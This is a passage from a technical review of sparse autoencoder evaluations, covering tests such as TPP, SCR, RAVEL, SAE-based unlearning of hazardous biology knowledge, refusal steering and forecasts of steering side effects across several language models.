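| Latents ablated | Harry Potter probe | Narnia probe | Tolkien probe |
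|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Narnia | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Tolkien | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The targeted probes lose 0.30 accuracy on average and the others lose 0.04, so the TPP score is 0.26. But a developer who wants to remove Harry Potter needs only the first row, where the Narnia probe loses a third as much accuracy as the Harry Potter probe. This side effect can't be seen from the overall average.

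It also helps to look at the two averages separately, because very different drops can give the same score. Drops of 0.05 and 0.01 give a score of 0.04, and so do drops of 0.40 and 0.36. In the first case the ablation hardly affected the target, perhaps because the concept is spread over many more latents. In the second it removed the target and nearly everything else. Karvonen and colleagues vary the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500 in SAEBench and focus on 20, which they consider a practical number for a person to inspect.

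TPP doesn't show how the model's behaviour changes, because the probes read the altered activations directly and the later layers never run. TPP scores also need care when compared between layers, because a probe's accuracy can't fall as far if it starts low. In a test on Pythia-1B, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real one. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP scores across models for this reason. The same problem could arise between an early layer and a late one if their probes differ in accuracy.

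### Spurious Correlation Removal

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) tests whether ablating one concept in a biased classifier leaves another concept intact. It adapts SHIFT, in which a person inspects the latents behind a classifier's decisions and ablates the irrelevant ones.

In one version, the researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier can therefore rely on gender as well as profession. They train a second probe to recognise gender, find the latents with the largest attribution to it, and set them to zero. Finally, they test the original classifier, without retraining it, on a balanced set with men and women in both professions. The score is

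$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

where $A_{base}$ and $A_{abl}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the ablation, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the ablation raises accuracy from 0.62 to 0.78 and the best possible accuracy is 0.94, the score is 0.5. If the ablated latents also carry information about profession, the gain is smaller, and the score can even be negative.

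In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person in SHIFT with a language model that judged which latents were relevant. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench omits the filter.

SCR works only if the classifier has picked up the unwanted correlation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tested it on photographs of waterbirds and land birds, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The three image models didn't seem to use the background, so there was almost no lost accuracy to recover, and the scores were noisy and uninformative. The paper's final evaluation keeps TPP but not SCR.

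### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests the model's own answers. Its dataset has five types of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, language and continent. The aim is to change one attribute without changing the others.

Suppose the target attribute is the continent. The prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the researchers replace the continent latents at the word "Paris" with the values they take at "Tokyo" in another sentence. If the model now outputs "Asia", the intervention has changed the target attribute. They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the output should still be "French".

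The cause score is the proportion of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the second entity's value. The isolation score is the proportion of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \frac{\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso}}{2}$$

An intervention with no effect would score about 50%, because it would fail on cause and do perfectly on isolation. In the first results for SAEs, an SAE with 16,384 latents in Llama2-7B did no better, scoring 48.6% on unfamiliar entities and 46.8% on unfamiliar prompts. The best method, which learned a subspace from labelled examples of successful interventions, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. Replacing more of the representation generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score, so the two separate scores are more informative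 than their average.

How the latents were chosen may explain part of the SAE's poor result. Huang and colleagues chose them with a linear classifier that predicted the attribute, whereas SAEBench trains a mask to choose latents by their effect on both cause and isolation. Chanin (2026) used the SAEBench procedure in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and measured an overall score of 0.706 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The cause score was 0.676, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74. The model and the attributes selected also differed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the mask.

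Some concepts may be inseparable in the model itself. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, as were latitude and longitude. Language and continent could be separated. If the Harry Potter concept were tied to British boarding schools in the same way as the hard pairs, a better SAE at the same layer might not separate them.

RAVEL covers only attributes with known answers, and it intervenes only on the last token of the entity's name. SAEBench also leaves the reconstruction error out of this test, because including it lowered the scores. A layer with a poor reconstruction can therefore score badly even if its latents separate the attributes well.

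### Results for more than 200 SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues ran these three tests and five others in SAEBench. One design they tested, the Matryoshka SAE, has nested groups of latents. The smallest group must reconstruct the activation on its own, and each larger group adds detail. Their clearest result was that, among SAEs with 65,000 latents and typical sparsity, this design did best on TPP, SCR, RAVEL and feature absorption. But it did worse than TopK on the older proxy, reconstruction quality at a given sparsity, so anyone choosing an SAE by that proxy would have rejected the design that separated concepts best.

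As Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction improved for all designs, but SCR scores fell for most of them and generally rose for Matryoshka. They suspect the scores fell because of feature splitting, which spreads a concept over more latents, so that ablating 20 of them removes less of it. But most designs still did worse at larger widths when they ablated more latents, so the fixed number of ablated latents doesn't fully explain the decline.

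In their March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues note that the Matryoshka advantage may shrink or disappear in narrower SAEs, and the SCR advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M. The main comparisons used only one layer per model.

TPP and RAVEL scores were highest for SAEs with more than 400 active latents per token, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. But the separability score of Fereidouni and colleagues was higher for sparser SAEs. Although they studied a different layer and a narrower range of sparsity, the contrast suggests that a developer could choose a different SAE depending on whether the test involves an intervention.

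TPP is also noisy. Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, ablating 50 latents, and got an average score of 0.094. Scores from two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.004 for the RAVEL score. A developer who ran TPP once per layer could easily pick a layer by chance.

With 500 latents ablated, TPP was less noisy, but both TPP and SCR scores fell as the SAEs received more training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin concludes that neither test should be used to evaluate SAEs. However, the 2024 paper found that TPP scores rose on average during training with up to 50 latents ablated, and SAEBench treats 500 as too many for its main comparisons. The decline is therefore weaker evidence than the noise against TPP at its usual settings. SCR's problem is more serious because its scores also fell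 for two of four SAEs with only 10 latents ablated.

### Removing hazardous biology

Developers also want to know whether a model keeps its general abilities after an intervention. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran an early test of this in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models, using biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

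They compared how often each latent fired on a target set of biology texts and on a retain set of Wikipedia articles. They discarded latents that fired too often on the retain set, for example on more than 1% of tokens. From the rest, they took those that fired most often on the target set and clamped them to a negative value whenever they fired.

Like the contrast score in SAUCE, this filter can miss a serious overlap with a single concept. If Narnia tokens made up 0.5% of the retain set, a latent that fired on all of them and on no other retain tokens would pass the 1% threshold.

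Ablation had almost no effect in the paper's detailed example. With a latent for evolution and natural selection set to zero, the model still correctly answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats with a probability above 0.99. Clamping the latent to around $-20$ made the model switch to a wrong answer with a similarly high probability. The loss on ordinary web text barely changed, and accuracy on unrelated exam questions didn't fall until the clamp went below $-30$.

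Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents and found that larger interventions did more damage. They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on the target texts. They measured side effects with four subjects from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. For similar amounts of unlearning, the SAE method reduced MMLU accuracy more than RMU did, but seemed to cause less additional loss on web text. Which method looks more selective therefore depends on how side effects are measured.

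They also tested whether the decoder directions mattered by clamping a random latent instead whenever a chosen latent fired. In Gemma-2-2B this made unlearning much less effective, as one would expect if the original directions represented biology knowledge. In the older Gemma-2B it made no such difference, so there the SAE may have mainly detected biology texts, and any large change to the activations may have disrupted the answers. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that a latent's direction represents the concept.

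SAEBench turns this procedure into a score with a fixed limit on side effects. Karvonen and colleagues test 16 combinations of threshold, number of latents and clamping strength for each SAE. They discard any that reduce accuracy on the selected MMLU questions below 99%, then report the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among the remaining combinations. The limit makes SAEs easier to compare, but its strictness depends on the questions. With the 300 questions that Farrell and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B, it would allow three new mistakes.

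### Dynamic SAE Guardrails

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, argued that the problem was how Farrell and colleagues had used SAEs. Their own method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), changes both the choice of latents and the decision to intervene.

To choose latents, they divide each latent's mean squared activation on the target set by its mean squared activation on the retain set. They keep the 5% of latents with the highest ratios, and from these choose the ones with the largest mean squared activation on the target set. Squaring gives more weight to strong activations, whereas Farrell's filter counts weak and strong activations equally.

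DSG then considers the whole input before changing anything. For an input $x$ with $T$ tokens, it computes

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which at least one chosen latent is active}}{T}$$

The method intervenes only if $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold, such as one that 95% of retain texts fall below. A single mention of a virus in a history question would rarely trigger the intervention. When the method does intervene, it clamps the chosen latents to a negative value on every token.

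The comparison used Gemma-2-2B and the same 99% limit on MMLU. DSG reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 29.64%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 50.00% with RMU and 59.22% with Farrell's method. In a separate comparison without the trigger, the new way of choosing latents lowered biology accuracy by an average of 8% at the same clamping strengths. But strong clamping still reduced MMLU accuracy, so the trigger was important for avoiding side effects.

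DSG achieves this selectivity without making the latents less entangled. If a latent activates on text about both Hogwarts and Narnia, the trigger can prevent intervention on most other text, but DSG will still intervene fully on a Narnia passage that activates enough of the chosen latents.

The MMLU questions are a weak test of this problem. They cover history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but not ordinary biology, which probably overlaps most with hazardous biology. With both DSG and Farrell's method, accuracy fell only on human ageing, and by only two or three questions. Testing the removal of Harry Potter knowledge with geography questions would have the same weakness. Low scores on the target questions also don't establish that the knowledge is gone, since the weights are unchanged.

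### Steering refusal

Strengthening a concept can also damage unrelated abilities. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, to refuse more harmful requests. They looked at which latents fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tested the candidates, and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently. They then clamped it to 10 or 12:

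| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.33% | 90.65% | 96.02% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.03% | 40.63% | 68.36% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.00% | 60.11% | 53.82% |
| GSM8K accuracy (school mathematics) | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% |

The increase in refusals of safe prompts is a fairly direct side effect. The lower benchmark scores are harder to explain, because the researchers found no refusals in the model's benchmark answers. Accuracy fell in every broad MMLU category, including harmless subjects such as mathematics. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal had similar effects, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 67.95% to 59.09%.

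Entanglement between the refusal latent and general abilities may explain only part of the benchmark loss. O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a latent for Western philosophy, and some scores fell even further, which suggests that much of the damage comes from forcing any latent to be strongly active throughout the text. A benchmark loss therefore combines entanglement with the general harm of a large intervention. Clamping an unrelated latent at the same layer, with a push of the same size, would help to separate the two.

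### What the tests cost

Karvonen and colleagues timed the SAEBench tests on one consumer graphics card, using SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing, an activation measure that trains a classifier on a few latents, is included for comparison. The last column gives the total for 26 layers with one SAE each. It is an upper estimate because it includes the setup time for every layer.

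| Test | Minutes per SAE | Setup in minutes | Hours for 26 layers | Runs the later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 3 | 15 | 7.8 | No |
| TPP | 2 | 5 | 3.0 | No |
| SCR | 6 | 22 | 12.1 | No |
| Unlearning | 10 | 33 | 18.6 | Yes |
| RAVEL | 45 | 45 | 39.0 | Yes |

Intervening can take less time than measuring activations. TPP and sparse probing both work from stored activations, but TPP is faster here, partly because it uses fewer datasets. RAVEL takes much longer because it trains a mask for each attribute and runs the model to get its answers. Running TPP five times to reduce noise would still take less than half as long as running RAVEL once.

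The developer has to repeat the tests of retained abilities for every combination of latents and strength they try, whereas the activation measures need only one record of each passage. Steering tests, such as the selectivity score of Mueller and colleagues, also have to be repeated for each combination. Each retained ability the developer checks adds more work, and the tests will miss damage to any ability they don't cover.

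## Do activation measures predict the side effects of an intervention?

The studies that have compared low-compute measures with the results of interventions find that the measures partly predict side effects, but not well enough to replace testing the intervention. More reliable activation measures would save developers a lot of work by showing in advance which latents are safe to change.

### Four concepts with known labels

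Measuring side effects on every concept in a text requires knowing which concepts it contains. Mueller and colleagues therefore generated labelled sentences from a grammar that gave each sentence a voice (active or passive), a tense (past or present), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

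They also used the grammar to control how often two concepts occurred together. In some versions of the training data, the correlation between science and positive sentiment was as high as 1. An SAE trained on such data might merge the two concepts into one latent. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs at the middle layer of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They also trained two less common designs. One, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, and they trained it at the last layer.

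The activation measures gave mostly good results. Disentanglement and informativeness, two of the DCI scores, were high for every SAE design, but completeness was low. For most designs, a classifier needed about ten latents per concept, but with ReLU SAEs it was still improving between 10 and 50 latents.

Steering moved the target concept in the intended direction, but it also moved many of the other concepts. Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues had expected steering to be selective. If it failed, they expected the cause to be a weak effect on the target, since a single latent carries only part of a concept.

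### Steering selectivity and independence

For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, the researchers picked the latent whose activation correlated with it most strongly. They clamped that latent to five times its highest activation in the training data, added the reconstruction error back, and ran the remaining layers. They then used classifiers at the last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a value is present to the probability that it is absent.

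Let $\Delta_{i \to j}$ be the change in the log-odds of value $j$ after steering the latent for value $i$. The steering selectivity of that latent, and the independence of value $i$, are

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i \to i}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{i \to j}|}, \qquad I_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i \to i}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{j \to i}|}$$

Both sums leave out every value of the same concept as $i$, because making a sentence more positive necessarily makes it less negative. Selectivity is low if the latent for positive sentiment also changes tense or domain, and independence is low if the latents for tense or domain also change positive sentiment.

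The sum in the denominator doesn't include the target, so neither score is a share of the total change, and both can exceed 1. A selectivity of 1 means that the target changed as much as all the unrelated values put together. The averages were mostly well below that, as the following table shows, with the highest score for any single latent or concept value in brackets:

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
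|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

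At a selectivity of 0.25, the changes in unrelated values add up to four times the change in the target. Each concept has seven to nine unrelated values, so each value moves about half as much as the target on average. A latent that moved everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so even the lowest average is about twice that score. But a developer who wants to change only sentiment would hardly accept a shift half as large in tense. The score also depends on how many concepts the researchers label, since each additional concept adds to the denominator.

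The lowest scores come from unusual SAEs. In the ReLU SAEs for Gemma, about half of the latents were active at once, compared with fewer than 1% in the TopK SAEs. The TopK SAEs were more selective in all four comparisons with ReLU. They also needed fewer latents to identify a concept, so one activation measure ranked the two designs correctly, even though disentanglement was high for both. Two designs are too few to establish a pattern. Still, the study is evidence that a high disentanglement score doesn't guarantee selectivity, and weaker evidence that activation measures contain no information about selectivity.

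Correlated training data doesn't seem to explain the side effects. When the correlation between science and positive sentiment rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average selectivity went up in four of the six cases and down in two. Five times the maximum activation is a strong clamp, which may explain part of the side effects. O'Brien and colleagues found that strongly clamping even an unrelated latent harmed a model's abilities.

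Another possible explanation is that the latents that best detect a concept in the input are often not the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with latents chosen by their estimated effect on the classifiers at the last layer. Steering these latents changed the target concept much more, but it also changed the other concepts more, and selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

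The mismatch is less surprising given that the disentanglement score depends only on when each latent fires. Replacing every decoder direction with a random vector would not change the score, although steering would then do something completely different.

### Why additive effects can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether latents interfere with each other. They call two latents disjoint if the effect of steering both at once equals the sum of their separate effects. They steered pairs of latents at five strengths and compared the actual change in log-odds with this sum. The sum predicted the actual change with an $R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00, even with highly correlated training data.

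It would be easy to read this as evidence that the latents control separate concepts, but it isn't. Consider a latent for science and a latent for positive sentiment with these effects on the log-odds:

| Latents steered | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +2 | +4 |
| Positive sentiment | +3 | +2 |
| Both | +5 | +6 |

The effects add up exactly, so $R^2$ would be 1, but each latent changes the other concept more than its own, with selectivities of 0.5 and 0.67.

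If the later layers were linear, the combined effect of two pushes would equal the sum of their separate effects, whatever the directions of the pushes. The $R^2$ therefore measures how close the response is to linear. It doesn't measure selectivity, which depends on which concepts each push affects. Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing that two mechanisms don't interact is not enough to establish that they are independent.

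Additivity is still useful to developers. If it holds, they can predict the effect of combining latents by adding their individual effects, so testing 20 latents separately can replace testing all 190 pairs. They could also look for a second latent that cancels a side effect of the first. However, the experiment covered only pairs of latents and their effects on two concept values, science and positive sentiment, as measured by classifiers. It doesn't show that effects on generated text also add up.

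### Forecasting side effects from decoder crowding

Disentanglement doesn't include the decoder directions, so a measure that does might predict side effects better. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict the side effects of steering 300 latents in each of four models, using only statistics available before any intervention.

One of these statistics is decoder crowding, the average absolute cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and the most similar decoder directions in the same SAE. A value near 0 means the direction is almost perpendicular to its neighbours, and a value near 1 means it is almost parallel to them. Other statistics include the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, how often and how strongly the latent fires, and how many other latents fire at the same time. Duan also computed the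 latent's direct effect on the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token), which is the effect the decoder direction would have if it skipped the later layers.

He then added each decoder direction to the last token of Wikipedia passages, with a strength of 1, and measured two kinds of side effect. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in the logits on each passage and the mean change across passages. It is 1 if steering always changes the logits in the same direction. Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer's SAE whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

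The argument for why crowding should matter starts from a first-order approximation. If $u_j(h)$ is the activation of latent $j$ at the later layer, given the activation vector $h$ at the steered layer, then adding $\alpha d_i$ changes it by

$$u_j(h + \alpha d_i) - u_j(h) \approx \alpha \, \nabla u_j(h) \cdot d_i$$

The gradient $\nabla u_j(h)$ is the direction in which latent $j$ is most sensitive to changes. If it is perpendicular to $d_i$, steering along $d_i$ has no first-order effect on latent $j$. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.3, a push of strength 1 changes latent $j$ by about 0.3, which counts as collateral. At a similarity of 0.03, the change is too small to count, but it would count if the push were twice as strong. A direction in a crowded neighbourhood is close to many other directions that the model uses, so it probably overlaps with the gradients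 of many later latents.

This argument is incomplete because crowding compares directions within the steered layer, while the gradients depend on later layers. The approximation also holds only for small pushes. Duan uses the argument to motivate the statistics and relies on the experiment to show which of them work.

For the forecasts, he fitted a linear regression on some of the latents and tested it on the rest. The results below are rank correlations, which are 1 if the forecasts put the latents in exactly the right order and 0 if the order is unrelated. The regression excluded activation strength, and the gains are averages over eight measures of side effects:

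| Model | Forecast of stability | Forecast of collateral spread | Average gain over firing frequency | Average gain over activation strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.390 | 0.249 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.613 | 0.421 | 0.299 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.396 | 0.381 | 0.193 | 0.182 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.447 | 0.631 | 0.451 | 0.386 |

The forecasts beat both simple baselines in every model, by the least in Gemma. The stability figures use the signed cosine. When the sign is ignored, as in the main measure of Duan's later test, the correlation for Gemma was only 0.03.

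Crowding was the best single predictor of collateral spread in GPT-2-small, with a correlation of 0.466. In Pythia, latents with more crowded directions had less stable effects, but crowding did not help predict collateral spread. The direct effect on the logits was the best predictor of collateral spread in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder direction was the best predictor of stability in Gemma. A developer would therefore have to refit the predictor for each model, which requires steering a few hundred latents first.

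Some of these correlations may reflect the length of the added vector rather than its direction. The decoder directions in Llama's SAE differ in length, and adding a longer one changes more latents. After Duan corrected for the size of the effect, the stability forecasts held up in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, but not in Gemma. Duan did not apply this correction to the collateral counts.

### Testing the forecasts on new passages

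Duan then used the forecasts to choose latents. He ranked latents that he had left out of the fitting, took a group that the regression predicted to be clean and a group that it predicted to be messy, and steered both on new passages. For this test he divided the collateral count by the size of the change in the logits, so that weak latents wouldn't look clean merely because they did little. The label "n.s." marks differences that weren't statistically significant:

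| Model | Latents per group | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 32 | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 0.174 and 0.214 (n.s.) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 0.220 and 0.212 (n.s.) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

The clean latents were better on both measures only in GPT-2. The difference in collateral there wasn't significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and it weakened when Duan doubled the strength. The clearest reduction in collateral was in Llama, where the clean group had 26% less than the messy group for effects of the same size. In Gemma the reduction was 4%, and the clean latents were, if anything, less stable. The Gemma SAEs came from Gemma Scope, so this result is discouraging for anyone who works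 with it.

Comparing the best group with the worst also overstates the method's benefit, because a developer without a forecast wouldn't deliberately pick the worst latents. The clean group in GPT-2 had 9% less collateral than latents chosen at random, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its advantage in stability was still significant.

The steering was also very mild. In GPT-2, the average change in the model's predictions rounded to zero at three decimal places. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp latents beyond their observed range to get an interesting effect. The first-order argument is least reliable for steering that strong.

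High collateral spread doesn't necessarily mean low selectivity either, because the experiment had no labelled concepts to separate intended changes from unintended ones. Steering a Hogwarts latent at layer 8 should change Hogwarts latents at layer 10, and collateral spread counts those changes too. A latent with a large count could therefore be affecting many unrelated concepts or many parts of the intended one.

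The most important limitation for choosing a layer is that Duan steered at only one layer per model. His method ranks the latents within an SAE, which doesn't justify ranking SAEs at different layers by their average crowding. Within Pythia, greater crowding went with lower stability. But Pythia had twice the average crowding of Gemma (0.37 versus 0.18) and about four times the stability, so average crowding would not have predicted which model was more stable. The models also differ in many other ways, and two layers of one model would differ less.

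Duan repeated the Llama experiment at the same layers with SAEs that had four times as many latents. The forecasts still beat the baselines, but using them to choose latents helped less reliably, and the benefit shifted from collateral to stability.

### Latents that track a symbol but do not steer

Low stability means that the same intervention does different things in different passages. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this variation directly. They ablated one latent at a time in every context where it was active and recorded the change in the logits:

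$$\Delta_i(x) = \phi(\hat{x} - f_i(x)\, d_i) - \phi(\hat{x})$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the remaining layers, which turn an activation vector into logits. Both terms start from the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so the comparison excludes the reconstruction error. The later layers' response depends on the rest of the context, so each latent produces a range of changes in the logits.

Hoang and colleagues then looked at the shape of each cloud. In the simplest case, all the changes point in one direction, and steering the latent has a predictable effect. Otherwise the changes may flip sign between contexts, combine a few directions, or scatter with no simple structure. The simplest case was rare in all three SAEs they examined, each with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

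They explain part of the variation with the programming distinction between a value and a pointer to a value. A value-like latent is associated with fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France, and a pointer-like latent with an operation whose result depends on the prompt. In one of their tasks, the prompt contains invented rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to complete the rule for a new name. A latent could fire in exactly the prompts that contain "storpist" and be essential for the answer. But if another prompt paired "storpist" with a different invented word, ablating the latent would lower that word's score instead. Adding the latent's direction to an unrelated text wouldn't push the model towards any particular word.

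Such a latent could score very well on activation measures and still be useless for steering. In the Harry Potter example, a latent that helps the model repeat a character's name might fire often on the target set. But the model would be copying the name from the passage, so strengthening the latent in another story would not introduce Harry.

Hoang and colleagues looked for pointer-like latents using tasks that involve copying a sequence, matching words to labels and applying invented rules. They found between 4 and 78, depending on the task and the SAE. They looked for value-like latents using the RAVEL task of changing a city's country, and found between 2,828 and 12,900 per SAE. The effects of the pointer-like latents were mostly scattered. The effects of the value-like latents more often had some structure, but usually covered several directions. This makes sense for a latent that helps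 the model recall countries, because ablating it would affect "France" in a sentence about Paris and "Japan" in a sentence about Tokyo.

The two groups of latents may differ partly because the researchers found them in different ways. The RAVEL procedure chooses latents by the results of interventions, while the search for pointer-like latents started from those that were active just before the answer. But the general finding that effects vary with context fits Duan's results. He measured stability of only about 0.2 at the same layer of Gemma, using different SAEs and adding directions instead of ablating latents.

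### Interpretability and steering success

Developers often choose latents by reading descriptions of what makes them fire, assuming that a latent with a clear description will steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested a version of this assumption on whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on one middle layer from each of three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity.

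The interpretability measure was the automated score from SAEBench. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description. It then gets 14 new passages and predicts from the description which ones activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 100 latents per SAE. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so a model that always predicted no activation would score around 71% for a latent that rarely fires.

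To measure steering, they used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates the text that the steered model writes. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

which is low if any of the three ratings is low. A text that mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the user's question would score 0. Wang and colleagues tried six strengths for each latent, chose the best on five instructions, and computed the score on five others.

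More interpretable SAEs tended to be better at steering, but the relationship was weak. Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE in a pair also had the higher steering score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 at about 50 active latents per token. The correlation was 0.18 at 160 and slightly, but not significantly, negative at 520. The average correlation across the six levels of sparsity was 0.17, which could be due to chance. Some of the overall relationship may therefore exist because sparsity affects both scores, and interpretability scores may be less useful for comparing SAEs that are equally sparse.

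Wang and colleagues suspected that the many latents with little effect on the output were obscuring the relationship. To find the effective ones, they proposed a criterion called the change in token confidence. If $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely next tokens, the criterion is based on

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

They compute this value with and without amplifying the latent, and take the difference. They mainly used $k = 1$, so the value depends only on the most likely token. If amplifying a latent raises that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, $C_1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.22, a change of $-0.47$. They treat latents that cause large changes in either direction as the candidates for steering.

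The criterion worked better than choosing latents at random, and better than an earlier criterion, the output score, which measures how far amplifying a latent promotes the tokens most closely associated with it:

| Model | No selection | Output score | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

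Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the improvements in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.52% figure matches the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' improvements over no selection. They also tested several groups of candidate latents and kept the best group for each SAE, which may have inflated the results somewhat. All the scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

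After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. So once a developer has found the latents that steer best, the weak relationship among ordinary latents is little help in choosing between SAEs. An earlier version that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) released under the same title reported a correlation of $-0.07$ after selection, but this was between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection, not the final score. An SAE that steers badly at first has more room to improve, so the negative value doesn't mean that interpretable SAEs steer worse.

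The study measured whether steering succeeds, not whether it is selective. The ratings for fluency and following instructions would reveal general damage to the model's output. But no rating covers concepts other than the target, so a latent that introduces both Hogwarts and Narnia could get full marks for Hogwarts.

### How much a cheap measure tells

The results are easier to compare when expressed as the chance of ranking two candidates correctly. For interpretability and steering success, this chance was 65% before selecting latents and 54% afterwards. Duan's correlations for collateral spread, from 0.38 in Gemma to 0.63 in Llama, correspond to roughly 63% to 72% if the values follow a normal distribution. These odds are good enough to decide which latents to test first, but a developer who skipped the tests would often pick the worse of two latents. The figures come from comparisons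 within a layer, so the chance of ranking two layers correctly could be higher or lower.

Like TPP, token confidence involves an intervention but takes little compute. It requires only two runs of the model per prompt, and no generated text or judge. A developer with limited computing time may therefore learn more from a small intervention on many latents than from a more elaborate analysis of their activations.

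How well activation measures predict side effects also depends on the kind of intervention. Mueller, Duan and Wang all tested steering that strengthens a latent, including on text where it would normally be inactive, so a record of when the latent fires can't guarantee what the side effects will be. Ablating a latent, or clamping it only where it fires as Farrell and colleagues did, changes nothing on passages where it is inactive. For these interventions, low overlap between the target set and the retain set limits the damage to the retain set. Other concepts within the target passages can still be damaged, such as boarding schools in a scene at Hogwarts.

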